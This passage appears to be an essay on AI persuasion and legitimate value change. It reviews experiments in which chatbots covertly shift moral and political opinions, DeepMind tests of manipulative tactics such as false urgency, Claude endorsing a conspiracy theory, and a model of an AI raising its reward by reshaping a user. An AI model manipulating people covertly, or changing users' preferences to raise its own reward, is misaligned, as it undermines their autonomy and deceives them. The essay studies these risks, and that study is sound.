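Five minutes of talk raised the low ratings by 1.25 points and lowered the high ones by half a point, while ratings after small talk hardly changed. Teng and colleagues draw three conclusions that each go further than the data: that the chatbot changed people's core moral values, that the change lasted and even strengthened, and that people didn't notice the attempt.

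The design has a built-in problem, regression to the mean. Suppose your settled view of the judge's behaviour is a 6, but your ratings wobble, so you say 7 on some days and 5 on others. If you happen to say 7, your next rating will probably be lower even if nobody discusses it with you. Because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, this drift towards the middle would look like successful persuasion. The small-talk average doesn't show the drift, because the high ratings that tend to fall and the low ratings that tend to rise cancel out.

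Teng and colleagues saw the problem and split the small-talk cases into those that started above 5 and those that started below it. Neither group's ratings changed significantly during the five minutes, whereas the ratings the chatbot tried to change did. The difference between persuaded and matched cases was clear for the upward push (p = 0.008) and only just significant for the downward one (p = 0.045), so the immediate effect is probably real.

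The evidence that the persuasion lasted is much weaker. Between the conversation and the follow-up, high ratings in the small-talk group fell significantly without any persuasion, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered held steady. Teng and colleagues treat this as proof that the persuasion persisted, but it means that the untouched ratings were moving toward the persuaded ones. To show a lasting effect, they would have to compare the change from the first rating to the last in the two matched groups, which they don't report. When the chatbot tried to raise low ratings, those in the small-talk group also drifted up, and the difference between the groups over those two weeks was not significant (p = 0.120).

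The claim that the effect strengthened is even weaker. The standardised effect sizes grew, but neither set of ratings changed significantly between the end of the conversation and the follow-up. Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that made small talk, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that they did not notice the persuasion. But someone can find a chatbot likeable and convincing while knowing which view it is arguing for.

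It is also doubtful that the experiment measured values. The researchers chose cases that pilot participants had rated as moderately wrong, with an average confidence of only about 3.6 to 5.5 out of 9. Someone whose rating of the judge moves from 7 to 6 may care about fairness as much as before and have thought of an excuse for the judge. The effect also didn't spread far. Just after the conversation, the chatbot had some influence on how much punishment people wanted, but two weeks later there was no overall difference from the small-talk condition, even though the question concerned the same person and act.

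The chatbot's method closely resembles what happened to the persuaded community. The chatbot chose which considerations to raise and concealed its aim, and it had instructions to admit when it was uncertain.

### How much persuasion survives

The large studies of political opinion avoid the regression problem because the researchers choose the AI's position in advance and compare the results with a randomly assigned control group. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 AI models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. The most persuasive model moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers contacted people from one of the experiments a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

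They also tested what makes an AI persuasive. Giving the AI personal information so it could tailor its arguments to each person, which people often worry about, added less than one point. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked better than any of the psychological techniques they tried, and was 27% more effective than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

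*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI changed people's opinions more than human persuaders who had strong incentives to win. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament with more than 1,000 entrants, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice and were paid for their research. Its lead over the other groups was larger. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

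The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap only slightly. But the AI did no better than these practised debaters when it had to write messages as short as theirs and take as long over them. Under these limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the people being persuaded could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

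An AI that makes many claims quickly has an advantage in a first conversation, but the advantage shrinks with time. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with 2,782 of the people who had discussed political issues, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Earlier follow-ups of AI persuasion had stopped at two months, so these are the best figures available on how long it lasts.

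Most of the AI conversations' effect on opinions disappeared within a year, which is reassuring, but the decay also seems to slow down. If an opinion kept 40% of its remaining shift each month, only about 0.01% of the original shift would be left after ten months, whereas about 14% was left after the AI conversations. The 40% and 14% figures come from different studies with different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small part of the change lasts.

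### Changing what people do

An enforcer trying to detect value change might prefer to watch what people do, since saying something takes little effort. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant entering a name and email address on another website. The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

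The versions of the AI that changed opinions the most were not the ones that got the most people to act. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second, and neither differed significantly from zero. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, although it still increased them. This may be because opinions shifted mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

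Most of the extra signatures therefore reflect values people already held before the conversation. A sudden change in a community's behaviour could likewise mean that someone had prompted it to act on values it already held. A community could also change its mind about many things without acting differently for some time.

Donations followed a similar pattern over time. In the contest with human experts, an AI and a group of professional fundraisers each asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a longtime client of the fundraisers' company. People gave about 15 pence more after talking to the AI. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on what people gave.

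### Manipulation that is frequent and manipulation that works

None of these studies separates honest argument from manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to do so in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They distinguish two kinds of harm. The process of manipulation is harmful because it disrespects someone's judgment, even if it fails. The outcome is harmful if the person ends up believing or doing something that is bad for them.

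Researchers ran nine experiments on public policy, investment and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants read one-sided information cards. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one version the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, and in another they told it to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone. They then used another AI to search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency.

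The AI used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its responses when its instructions called for them, and in 8.8% when they didn't. On public policy, both versions of the AI changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. In the investment task, however, the manipulative version was better at strengthening beliefs that people already leaned towards, and in the health task it was better at reversing them.

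People were less likely to be persuaded when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and the AI may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask an AI for everyday advice on topics such as loneliness and investing. In some conversations the AI had a hidden aim, such as making the person more dependent on it. The researchers then scored the transcripts with four existing methods for detecting manipulation. Almost none of the scores had a detectable relation to how far people's beliefs had moved. The best was a general rating of persuasiveness, with a correlation of 0.14. AI models asked directly to predict the change did better, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, but even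 the best predictions accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between people.

The manipulated community's AI lied and made threats, unlike the persuaded community's AI. The DeepMind results suggest that persuasion without lies or threats could work about as well, at least on policy questions. An inspector searching the records for manipulative language might then find plenty in the manipulated community and little in the persuaded one, even though both communities' values had moved equally far.

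### Asking Claude for a verdict

In all these experiments, a researcher told the AI what to aim for. To find out what happens when nobody does, Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude over one week in December 2025. They define a value judgment as inauthentic if it doesn't fit the values of the person making it. Those values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured whether the person was handing moral judgments over to the AI. They call this the potential for distortion.

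The researchers had an AI grade each relevant conversation. A case is mild if the user occasionally asks for Claude's opinion on a moral question, moderate if they regularly want to be told whether they are a good person, and severe if they systematically leave their moral judgments to Claude and trust nobody else's. Severe cases appeared in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. For a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day, that would be at least ten thousand severe cases a day.

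In a typical case, a user described a quarrel with a partner and asked who was right, and Claude called the partner toxic or manipulative and recommended leaving. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. In the forest example, by contrast, the AI presses its view on someone who hasn't asked for it. Seeking such verdicts may also be harmless in many cases, since people have always asked friends and priests the same questions.

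In the 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found no case in which someone had actually made a value judgment at odds with their own values. This is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because their method could detect a case only if the person recognised the problem and expressed regret in the same conversation. Someone who has thoroughly absorbed another's values won't do that.

User ratings are more informative. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was much lower in the few conversations where people had apparently judged or acted against their own values. But it was again above average where people had come to believe something false, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed.

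This is probably because people rate a conversation poorly only once they realise that it misled them. Regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify distorted judgments and actions, so low ratings for those conversations are unsurprising. Most people who had adopted a false belief still held it and were pleased with the conversation. An AI company that trains its models to earn approval could therefore unintentionally encourage people to hand over their judgment. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that developers use to score answers during training, and found that choosing the answers it scored highest neither reduced this behaviour nor increased it much.

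There are other explanations for the high ratings. The people who rate conversations may not be typical, and the researchers couldn't know how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. Some people may also really want to defer, and may be right to do so. But if people's approval depends on whether they have noticed what happened to them, the manipulated community's approval of its creed is weak evidence that the creed is really its own.

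### From single opinions to a whole outlook

The changes in the manipulated and persuaded communities are far bigger than anything in these experiments. A people who prized self-government came to believe that machines should make public decisions, a change in principles that affects thousands of separate judgments. None of the experiments measured people's general principles before and after. Their results suggest that influence on one judgment spreads poorly to related judgments and actions. A chatbot that changed how wrong an act seemed had little lasting effect on how much punishment people wanted for it, and the arguments that changed people's opinions of a petition did least to get them to sign it. A persuader who wanted to change a whole outlook might have to change it topic by topic.

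An AI that talks to everyone every day could do that, and its effect would depend on whether the shifts in opinion accumulate. Suppose each conversation about a topic moves someone's opinion by 10 points, and 40% of any shift remains after a month. With one conversation a month, each adds 10 points to what is left of the earlier shifts, and the total levels off at 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. With one a week, about 80% of the shift remains until the next conversation, and the total levels off at almost 50 points. If the decay slows after the first month, as the later follow-up suggests, the totals would be higher.

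This calculation assumes that the fiftieth conversation works as well as the first, which seems unlikely. People get bored, reach the limit of how far their views will shift, or start to suspect a motive. But Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions that still need testing, and for now the results of single conversations are a poor guide to the effect of years of conversation. The models in these experiments are also out of date.

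The danger is probably smaller in one respect than the experiments suggest, because researchers paid people to listen to a single persuader, with nobody arguing the other side. Outside the laboratory, campaigns compete for attention, and people may hear one AI argue for stillness and another for ambition. If the two are equally persuasive, their effects might largely cancel out.

In another respect, the experiments may understate how far AI conversation can move people. After the conversation, participants went back to friends, newspapers and other chatbots that were independent of the persuader, which may be part of why their opinions drifted back. In the persuaded community, everyone a person might talk to has heard the same selection of truths. Competition between AI systems wouldn't necessarily help because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the companies that build them could decide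 which positions any of them will argue for.

All the participants were also adults who already had an opinion before they talked with the AI. Most members of the manipulated and persuaded communities grew up with their creed and have no earlier opinion to return to, so the fading that followed these conversations is no reason to expect their creed to fade.

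## Judging a change by how it came about

The persuasion experiments measured how far people's opinions moved, but an enforcer also needs to know whether the change was their own. In a process test, the enforcer tries to determine this by examining who or what caused the value change, by what means, and how much say the person had, while ignoring what the new values are. Election observers similarly check how people cast their votes and who counted them, without asking whether the winner deserved to win.

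A test of how a change came about suits an enforcer that doesn't want to take sides. The manipulated and self-directed communities hold the same creed, so an enforcer that judged the creed would have to pass both or fail both. A process test could fail only the manipulated one, without assuming that the ancestors were right about self-government. The enforcer would still need a view about which histories are acceptable.

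### Three people who came to love jazz

The researcher Nora Ammann offers such a view in *The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays about how AI may alter what people value. She calls a value change legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, borrowing the word from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. She leaves out the content of the new values because a change in a person's values also changes the standard by which they judge it. They may see the change as a loss beforehand and a gain afterwards, and it is unclear which judgment should count.

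Her examples are three people who don't start out loving jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert, but he suspects that his jazz-loving friend hears something valuable that he doesn't. He listens attentively for weeks, with difficulty at first, and comes to love jazz as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and mind-altering drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no view of jazz at first. Then a recommender system, the software that chooses what a platform shows each user, presents a long run of videos about the joys of jazz, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed with it.

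Ammann traces the difference to self-determination. She looks at how much the person directed the process and whether they could still slow it, stop it or change its course. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have gone to her first meetings freely, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to direct the process.

Finley's case is less clear. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley didn't go looking for jazz either, and the system chooses videos largely to make money for its owner. It may also encourage compulsive viewing, which would make it harder for Finley to stop. Ammann considers the change only partly legitimate. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* disputes the common claim that people have little or no control over this kind of influence, drawing on evidence about targeted advertising and about how people control their attention. If that is right, Finley's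 case is closer to Daniel's than to Elsa's.

The persuaded community resembles Finley, except that anyone its members could ask for a second opinion has watched the same videos.

Ammann presents her account as a starting point. She says self-determination doesn't settle every case, and she wants to test the idea on parenting and education. The account also has trouble with changes that people want but can't interrupt. Someone addicted to heroin might ask a clinic to lock the doors for a month, knowing that they will beg to leave. Ammann acknowledges the appeal of such cases, but she thinks it would be riskier to drop the requirement that people be able to interrupt a change. She accepts that this requirement would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people had a way to back out.

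People can also lose the wish to stop while remaining able to. In one puzzle, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more willing to commit murder. He is free to refuse, but each pill makes him more inclined to take the next one. An enforcer that checked only whether he was free to stop would find nothing wrong.

### The work of acquiring a value

Daniel's choice to spend weeks on music that bores him is odd, because he can't be motivated by a love of jazz that he doesn't have yet. To explain it, Ammann draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who calls the work of acquiring a value that one so far only dimly understands "aspiration". Callard calls the aspirant's reasons "proleptic". They appeal in part to the person Daniel is now, who trusts his friend's taste, but only the person he is trying to become could fully appreciate them.

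Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, answers a paradox she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson, which concludes that I can never give myself a new value. If the value follows from those I already have, I am only working out what I was already committed to, and if it doesn't, its arrival is not my doing. Callard replies that the aspirant, the person trying to acquire the value, takes guidance from the later self, whose values are the standard for whether the aspirant is getting it right. Parents and teachers can help with this work but can't do it for the aspirant.

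Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, describes two changes in her own life that show the contrast between self-cultivation and aspiration. She gave up vegetarianism because refusing her Hungarian relatives' cooking made her a bad guest, and she calls this self-cultivation because she already valued hospitality. Her doctorate in classics was aspiration, because when she began she could say only vaguely what was good about it, and she worked through thousands of pages of translation to find out.

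Both changes were her own work. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Callard separates such changes from those that merely happen to people by whether the person is responding to reasons. A woman changes herself when she cuts her hair because she thinks it will look better, but not when her friends cut it for a prank while she sleeps.

This criterion clearly rules out implants that take away people's goals, because the electric current removes a goal without the person seeing any reason to give it up. (The members might have had a reason to accept the implants.) But the persuaded community passes, because its members can point to the failed parliaments they studied. Even the manipulated community has reasons, although the wars it cites never happened. Responding to reasons is therefore too weak a requirement when somebody else decides which reasons people come across.

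Testing for aspiration also requires judging the content of values, not just how they changed. Callard assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better, and argues in her chapter *Self-Creation and Responsibility* that nobody can aspire to be a gangster if there is nothing of value in that life to learn about. An enforcer would therefore have to decide whether stillness is worth anything before it could decide whether the self-directed community had aspired to it. It would do better to borrow only the idea that people must take an active part in changing their values.

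### Values implanted overnight

Autonomy here means the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own. According to some theories, a person's autonomy depends only on how their desires fit together now. According to historical theories, it also depends on how the person came to have those desires. The philosopher Alfred Mele invented a case that shows why this history might matter.

Beth is the sweetest person you know. While she sleeps, a neurosurgeon implants in her many of the values of Chuck, who has murdered people without remorse. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour she had only found unpleasant before. The desire surprises her, so she checks it against her values. Because the surgeon has changed those too, she approves of the desire and acts on it. Chuck and Beth now have similar values and can reason equally well, yet many people would blame Chuck and excuse Beth.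 If those people are right, the reason must lie in Chuck's and Beth's histories, because the two hardly differ now.

John Christman proposed a historical condition for autonomy in 1991, which Mele examines in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). You are autonomous with respect to a desire if you paid attention to how it was developing and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted if you had paid attention. Your lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and your reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception. Beth was asleep, but the old Beth would surely have resisted the surgeon if she had been awake and watching.

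The timing of the question matters, because by the next morning the new Beth might be grateful. Christman's later book, *The Politics of Persons*, makes autonomy depend on whether people are alienated from their way of life. It allows for commitments so deep that people have never questioned them and could not give them up. This makes it easier to count a nun who can't imagine leaving her order as autonomous, but it also makes the manipulated community harder to fault, because its members don't feel at all alienated from their creed.

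Both versions demand a lot of self-knowledge. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman considers the objection that self-reflection seems to require more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Hardly anyone could list the conversations that made them conservative or vegetarian. An enforcer with good records might know more about those conversations than the people themselves, but it would still have to guess how those people would have reacted.

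Philosophers also disagree about why someone like Beth seems unfree. As Sripada explains in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, those who think free will is incompatible with determinism say that we notice her lack of ultimate control over her actions. Many of their opponents say that we notice damage to her psychological capacities. An enforcer can't use ultimate control to tell the communities apart, because nobody chooses their genes or upbringing, so even the self-directed community lacks it. Damage is more useful for this, since threatening people until they are afraid to doubt damages their capacity to reflect, and an implant that removes all their goals might too. It is much less obvious that hearing true statements in a particular order damages anything.

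### What counts as manipulation

An enforcer could list forbidden methods, with manipulation at the top, instead of asking how people would have reacted. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find that definitions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

An AI system has an incentive to change people if changing them would increase the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a causal diagram. If a path runs from the system's actions, through a user's tastes, to the system's reward, the system has an incentive to influence those tastes. For example, a recommender rewarded for viewing time might gain by making users fond of very long series. But a system may never learn to act on an incentive, and it could manipulate someone by chance without having one.

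Intent is meant to separate accidental changes from strategic ones. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the effect serves some objective. The system doesn't have to be conscious. Under one proposal they describe, an action is intended if the system took it, had alternatives, and expected it to turn out at least as well as any of them. Checking what the system expected requires access to its goals and its model of the world, which are often hard to find inside a modern AI.

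Covertness is how far people are unaware of the way a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They consider influence that people know about to be persuasion if those people meaningfully agree to it, and coercion if they don't. But it is hard to say what people have to know for influence not to be covert. Someone may realise that an algorithm chooses their videos without knowing what it was trained to achieve.

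Harm is the worst of the four for an enforcer that wants to stay neutral. Some influence that bypasses people's judgment seems beneficial, such as making organ donation the default. Deciding which changes in belief are harmful is also bound to be politically divisive. An enforcer that included harm in its definition would again be judging the content of values. But if it left harm out and condemned all intentional influence, it would have to ban software that puts maths exercises in the order that helps pupils most.

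Philosophers have argued most about covertness. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence. In one of its examples, you love martinis but ought not to drink. If your friends parade martinis in front of you, they tempt you, but you know what they are doing and can take it into account. If other friends secretly arrange for you to see accurate articles about the calories in alcohol, and you decide to stay sober, the paper says they manipulated you, even though everything you read was true and you made the better decision.

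The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar argue that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. They point out that many weaknesses in our thinking affect us just as much when we know about them, so people can be manipulated openly. They count it as manipulation to change someone's behaviour by undermining their power to choose what serves their own goals, for example by preying on their emotions.

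On the first view, the persuaded community's AI manipulated people if it kept its plan secret, as the chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment did on instruction. It could have avoided this charge by announcing that everyone would hear about failed parliaments first. On the second view, the announcement would make no difference if first impressions persisted anyway. An enforcer should probably side with Benn and Lazar, because an AI can easily publish a notice, and people who read it may still be unable to correct for the influence it describes. Disclosure is still worth requiring because some kinds of influence stop working once people know about them.

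A different problem with intent is that it is often unclear whose intent to look for. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, considers a social media user, Alice, who sees one photo after another of friends at parties, becomes dissatisfied with her quiet evenings, and then clicks on an advertisement for concert tickets. The company may not specifically intend to exploit her mood, and perhaps none of its employees do. It is also controversial whether an algorithm can intend anything.

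Jessica Pepp and colleagues, whose definition Graff discusses, define manipulation by what explains an influence rather than by intent. They call an influence manipulative only if its tendency to affect people as it does helps explain why it occurs. Suppose Alice's friend Brandon happened to invite her to the concert at the same low moment. He would have invited her whatever her mood, so her mood doesn't explain the invitation. The algorithm, by contrast, showed her those photos because similar sequences had led similar people to click. Graff thinks this definition is an improvement but objects that nobody can fully explain the output of a complex algorithm. He would hold companies responsible for any predictable and avoidable risk to people's autonomy, much as we hold careless drivers responsible for risks they never meant to create.

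### Letting people choose the acceptable methods

These definitions all impose somebody's view of which methods are acceptable. An enforcer could instead ask the people concerned. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of preference that the enforcer might ask about. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing that one didn't enjoy a trashy film. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences change. For example, you might be happy to become more religious by reading scripture but appalled to be made more religious by subliminal messages, even if you ended up with the same faith.

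This allows for differences between people that a single rule would miss. A community that hands down its values by religious authority can approve of that method, while a community of sceptics rejects it. It also explains why some outside influence is welcome. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives the example of one of its authors, who dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't. A system that gradually taught him to enjoy them would be making a change he wants.

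Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how its suggestions will change someone and ask permission first, much as film classifications warn people about violence before they buy a ticket. They acknowledge that the system could first change people's views on being changed (their meta-preferences), and then get their permission for everything else. It is unclear how easy that would be. They say that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but an AI enforcing a permanent guarantee would have a very long time to change them.

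### Childhood

Children don't choose their first language, their parents' religion or their primary school, and they can't stop their upbringing. If a change in values is legitimate only when it is self-determined from the start, everyone's values are suspect. Beth's case doesn't help us judge upbringing either, because she already had a character for the surgeon to override, and a newborn has none. In a closer case, also from Mele, a goddess designs a person from conception so that he will bring about a certain event thirty years later. She doesn't replace his values, because he never had any others.

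Most descendants in the manipulated and persuaded communities are in his position. The descendants in the self-directed community are too, except that their parents were not carrying out anyone's plan.

The best reply is to judge an upbringing by the adult it produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes basic autonomy from an ideal that perhaps nobody reaches, and holds that any plausible account of basic autonomy must include most adults. None of those adults chose their upbringing, so an unchosen upbringing can't rule out basic autonomy. An enforcer can reasonably ask whether the upbringing left people able to examine what it taught them. A school that teaches the creed would pass this test if it also taught children to weigh evidence, but not if it taught them to shun anybody who doubts.

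Parents who want their children to keep the faith may complain that this favours a liberal education. The complaint has some force, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories of autonomy stop being neutral between ways of life when they rule out lives of obedience that people freely choose. An enforcer could require only that adults be able to reflect on their commitments, not that they be able to abandon them. Christman's later theory requires roughly this. The enforcer would then interfere less with religious communities, but would also miss more indoctrination.

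### True statements in a chosen order

People can mislead others without lying. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about recent crashes, all of which happened. But every teacher leaves things out, and every textbook presents some topics before others. If selection were enough to make a change illegitimate, the self-directed community's change would be illegitimate too, because its members also read some books before others.

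It helps to separate what people heard from the order in which they heard it. Suppose that 60 of the 100 parliaments in history governed well. A student who has studied all 40 failures and 10 of the successes has seen a success rate of 20%. Once the student has studied all 100, the rate is 60%, and a perfectly rational student would hold the same view as one who began with the successes. If the order still affects the student's view, it does so through some weakness, such as clinging to first impressions. Exploiting that weakness looks like manipulation on Benn and Lazar's view. A student who never hears of the other 50 successes may have reasoned well from a misleading sample, and the fault then lies in what the AI left out.

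An enforcer can't tell from either point whether the AI was steering people towards the creed or just teaching history badly. The best way to find out is to look at what the AI did when its lessons failed. Carroll and colleagues describe a definition of an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects, and suggest that a system which adapts to keep its influence over someone appears to be planning. Suppose some pupils in the persuaded community began to admire explorers. If the AI responded by moving the exhausted explorers to an earlier lesson, and made similar changes whenever pupils drifted from the creed, then it was choosing its lessons to lead them to the creed. A maths program also adapts to its pupils' mistakes, but a pupil can check a proof without relying on the program.

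In the self-directed community, no such pattern should appear, because nobody was choosing the books with the creed in mind. Parents and preachers adjust their arguments when young people drift from the creed, but they disagree with each other and none of them controls the whole library. Looking for this pattern is the most promising way to tell the two communities apart by their histories. It requires detailed records of what the AI showed to whom and why, and the AI may be the only party that kept them.

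### People whose upbringing taught them not to object

Suppose an AI spends a century teaching people that asking where their values came from is ungrateful, and a second century teaching them the creed. If an enforcer then explains the whole history and asks whether they mind, they say no. They meet the first part of Christman's condition, and Ashton and Franklin's system would have obtained their consent.

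Checking people's desires against their own judgments about those desires doesn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem as a regress, because manipulation can taint those judgments as easily as the desires themselves, so the judgments need checking too, and so do the judgments used to check them.

Christman answers that acceptance counts only if nothing inhibited people's reflection. This is convincing for the manipulated community, where doubters lost their friends, but less so if the AI never punished anyone and only made the question seem rude. Every culture discourages some questions, and an enforcer that treated all such discouragement as a distortion would need its own view of how curious people should be.

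A better reply is to work backwards. Before accepting people's consent to the second century's teaching, the enforcer asks how they came to be so accepting, and whether the people at the start of the first century would have resisted that change. The questioning stops at the date when the AI's influence began. If that was 300 years ago, there are about twelve generations to examine, and the earliest had attitudes that the AI had not yet influenced. The same method shows what goes wrong in the Gandhi puzzle, since Gandhi can see where the pills lead before he has taken any.

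The drawback is that the first generation gets a veto over methods, which is narrower than a veto over values but could still do harm. Ancestors who thought girls should not learn to read would have resisted the process by which their great-granddaughters came to believe in equality, so the enforcer would have to record that belief as induced. It could avoid this by discounting the ancestors' objection to girls reading, but it would then be relying on its own view of which methods are acceptable instead of theirs.

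## Judging a change by who endorses it

An enforcer that doesn't want to rule on methods of changing values could ask people whether they approve of what they have become. This endorsement test suits an enforcer that wants to stay out of moral arguments, because the people it protects supply the standard. It would accept a religious conversion that the convert is glad of, but not one that left the convert longing to be rid of the new faith.

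The answer depends on when the enforcer asks, because the earlier self judges the change by the old values and the later self by the new ones. Another possible judge is an idealised self, a hypothetical version of the person who knows all the relevant facts and reasons well. Most members of the four communities were born into their way of life, so their nearest equivalent to an earlier self is an ancestor. All four communities pass if the enforcer asks the living, but they would probably fail if it could ask the ancestors, who prized self-government and discovery.

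### Approving of one's own desires

The classic account of endorsement, philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as wishing one didn't want it. Frankfurt thought that being a person requires wanting some of one's desires, rather than others, to lead to action.

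Frankfurt compared three drug addicts. The unwilling addict hates his craving and loses the struggle against it. The wanton addict doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Philosophers call theories like his hierarchical because they treat a desire as your own if you endorse it from a higher level.

A hierarchical theory explains what was wrong in the case of the woman with the thalamic electrode. She was an unwilling addict who begged her relatives to take the device away. The theory is less helpful with the four communities. Members of the manipulated and persuaded communities approve of their love of stillness. Members of the stimulated community have no particular goals and don't miss them, so they may be closer to wantons.

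Frankfurt added that although the willing addict takes the drug freely, his will is not free, because the craving would move him even if he came to hate it. An enforcer could turn this into a test by asking whether a desire would stop motivating a person who no longer approved of it. Implants keep producing contentment whatever their owners think of them, so the stimulated community fails. A member of the persuaded community who turned against the creed could presumably stop living by it, so that community passes.

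The test fails when someone implants the approval as well as the desire, as the surgeon did to Beth in Mele's story. Adding a third-order desire that endorses the approval only continues the regress, because that desire would need endorsing too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describe two answers Frankfurt gave to the regress. He first appealed to a decisive commitment, and later to being satisfied with one's motives, which means feeling no "restlessness or resistance" towards them.

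Satisfaction ends the regress, because an absence of objections needs no higher desire to support it. But satisfaction is also what a skilled manipulator would aim for. Doubters in the manipulated community were restless until isolation wore them down, and their great-grandchildren aren't restless.

Frankfurt accepted this. He held that if people fully identify with a desire, how they came to do so makes no difference. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) classes his theory as structural and contrasts it with the historical theories of Christman, Mele and Gerald Dworkin, which it calls procedural. The historical theories are more plausible in Beth's case, but an enforcer who used them would again have to judge the methods by which values were changed.

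### Bob and the conspiracy theories

People who design AI systems face the same problem in a form that allows calculation. They usually model decision-making as a Markov decision process, which has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and a reward function that scores the results. The reward function is supposed to represent what the user wants, and designers normally treat it as fixed.

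*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which the way a person scores events can change. The model represents everything that affects this scoring, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, as the person's cognitive state, θ. An AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so the AI can raise its score by changing the person who does the scoring.

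In the main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and a step without them turns him back. Ordinary Bob gives the AI 10 points for leaving him alone and −100 for showing him the theories. Converted Bob gives it 100 points for showing him the theories and −100 for leaving him alone. Ordinary Bob wants the AI never to show him the theories, even if he were to become a believer, and converted Bob wants it to keep showing them even if he were to stop believing.

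Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every evaluation the person could come to have. Bob's situation is ambiguous because one version of him wants the material every time and the other never wants it. Before anyone can say what the AI should do, they have to decide which evaluation counts.

The table shows three ways to decide, over three steps. R(θ, a) is the score Bob gives to action a when he is in state θ. He starts as ordinary Bob, θ₀.

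| Whose evaluation counts | Formula | Always show | Never show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step (real-time reward) | R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
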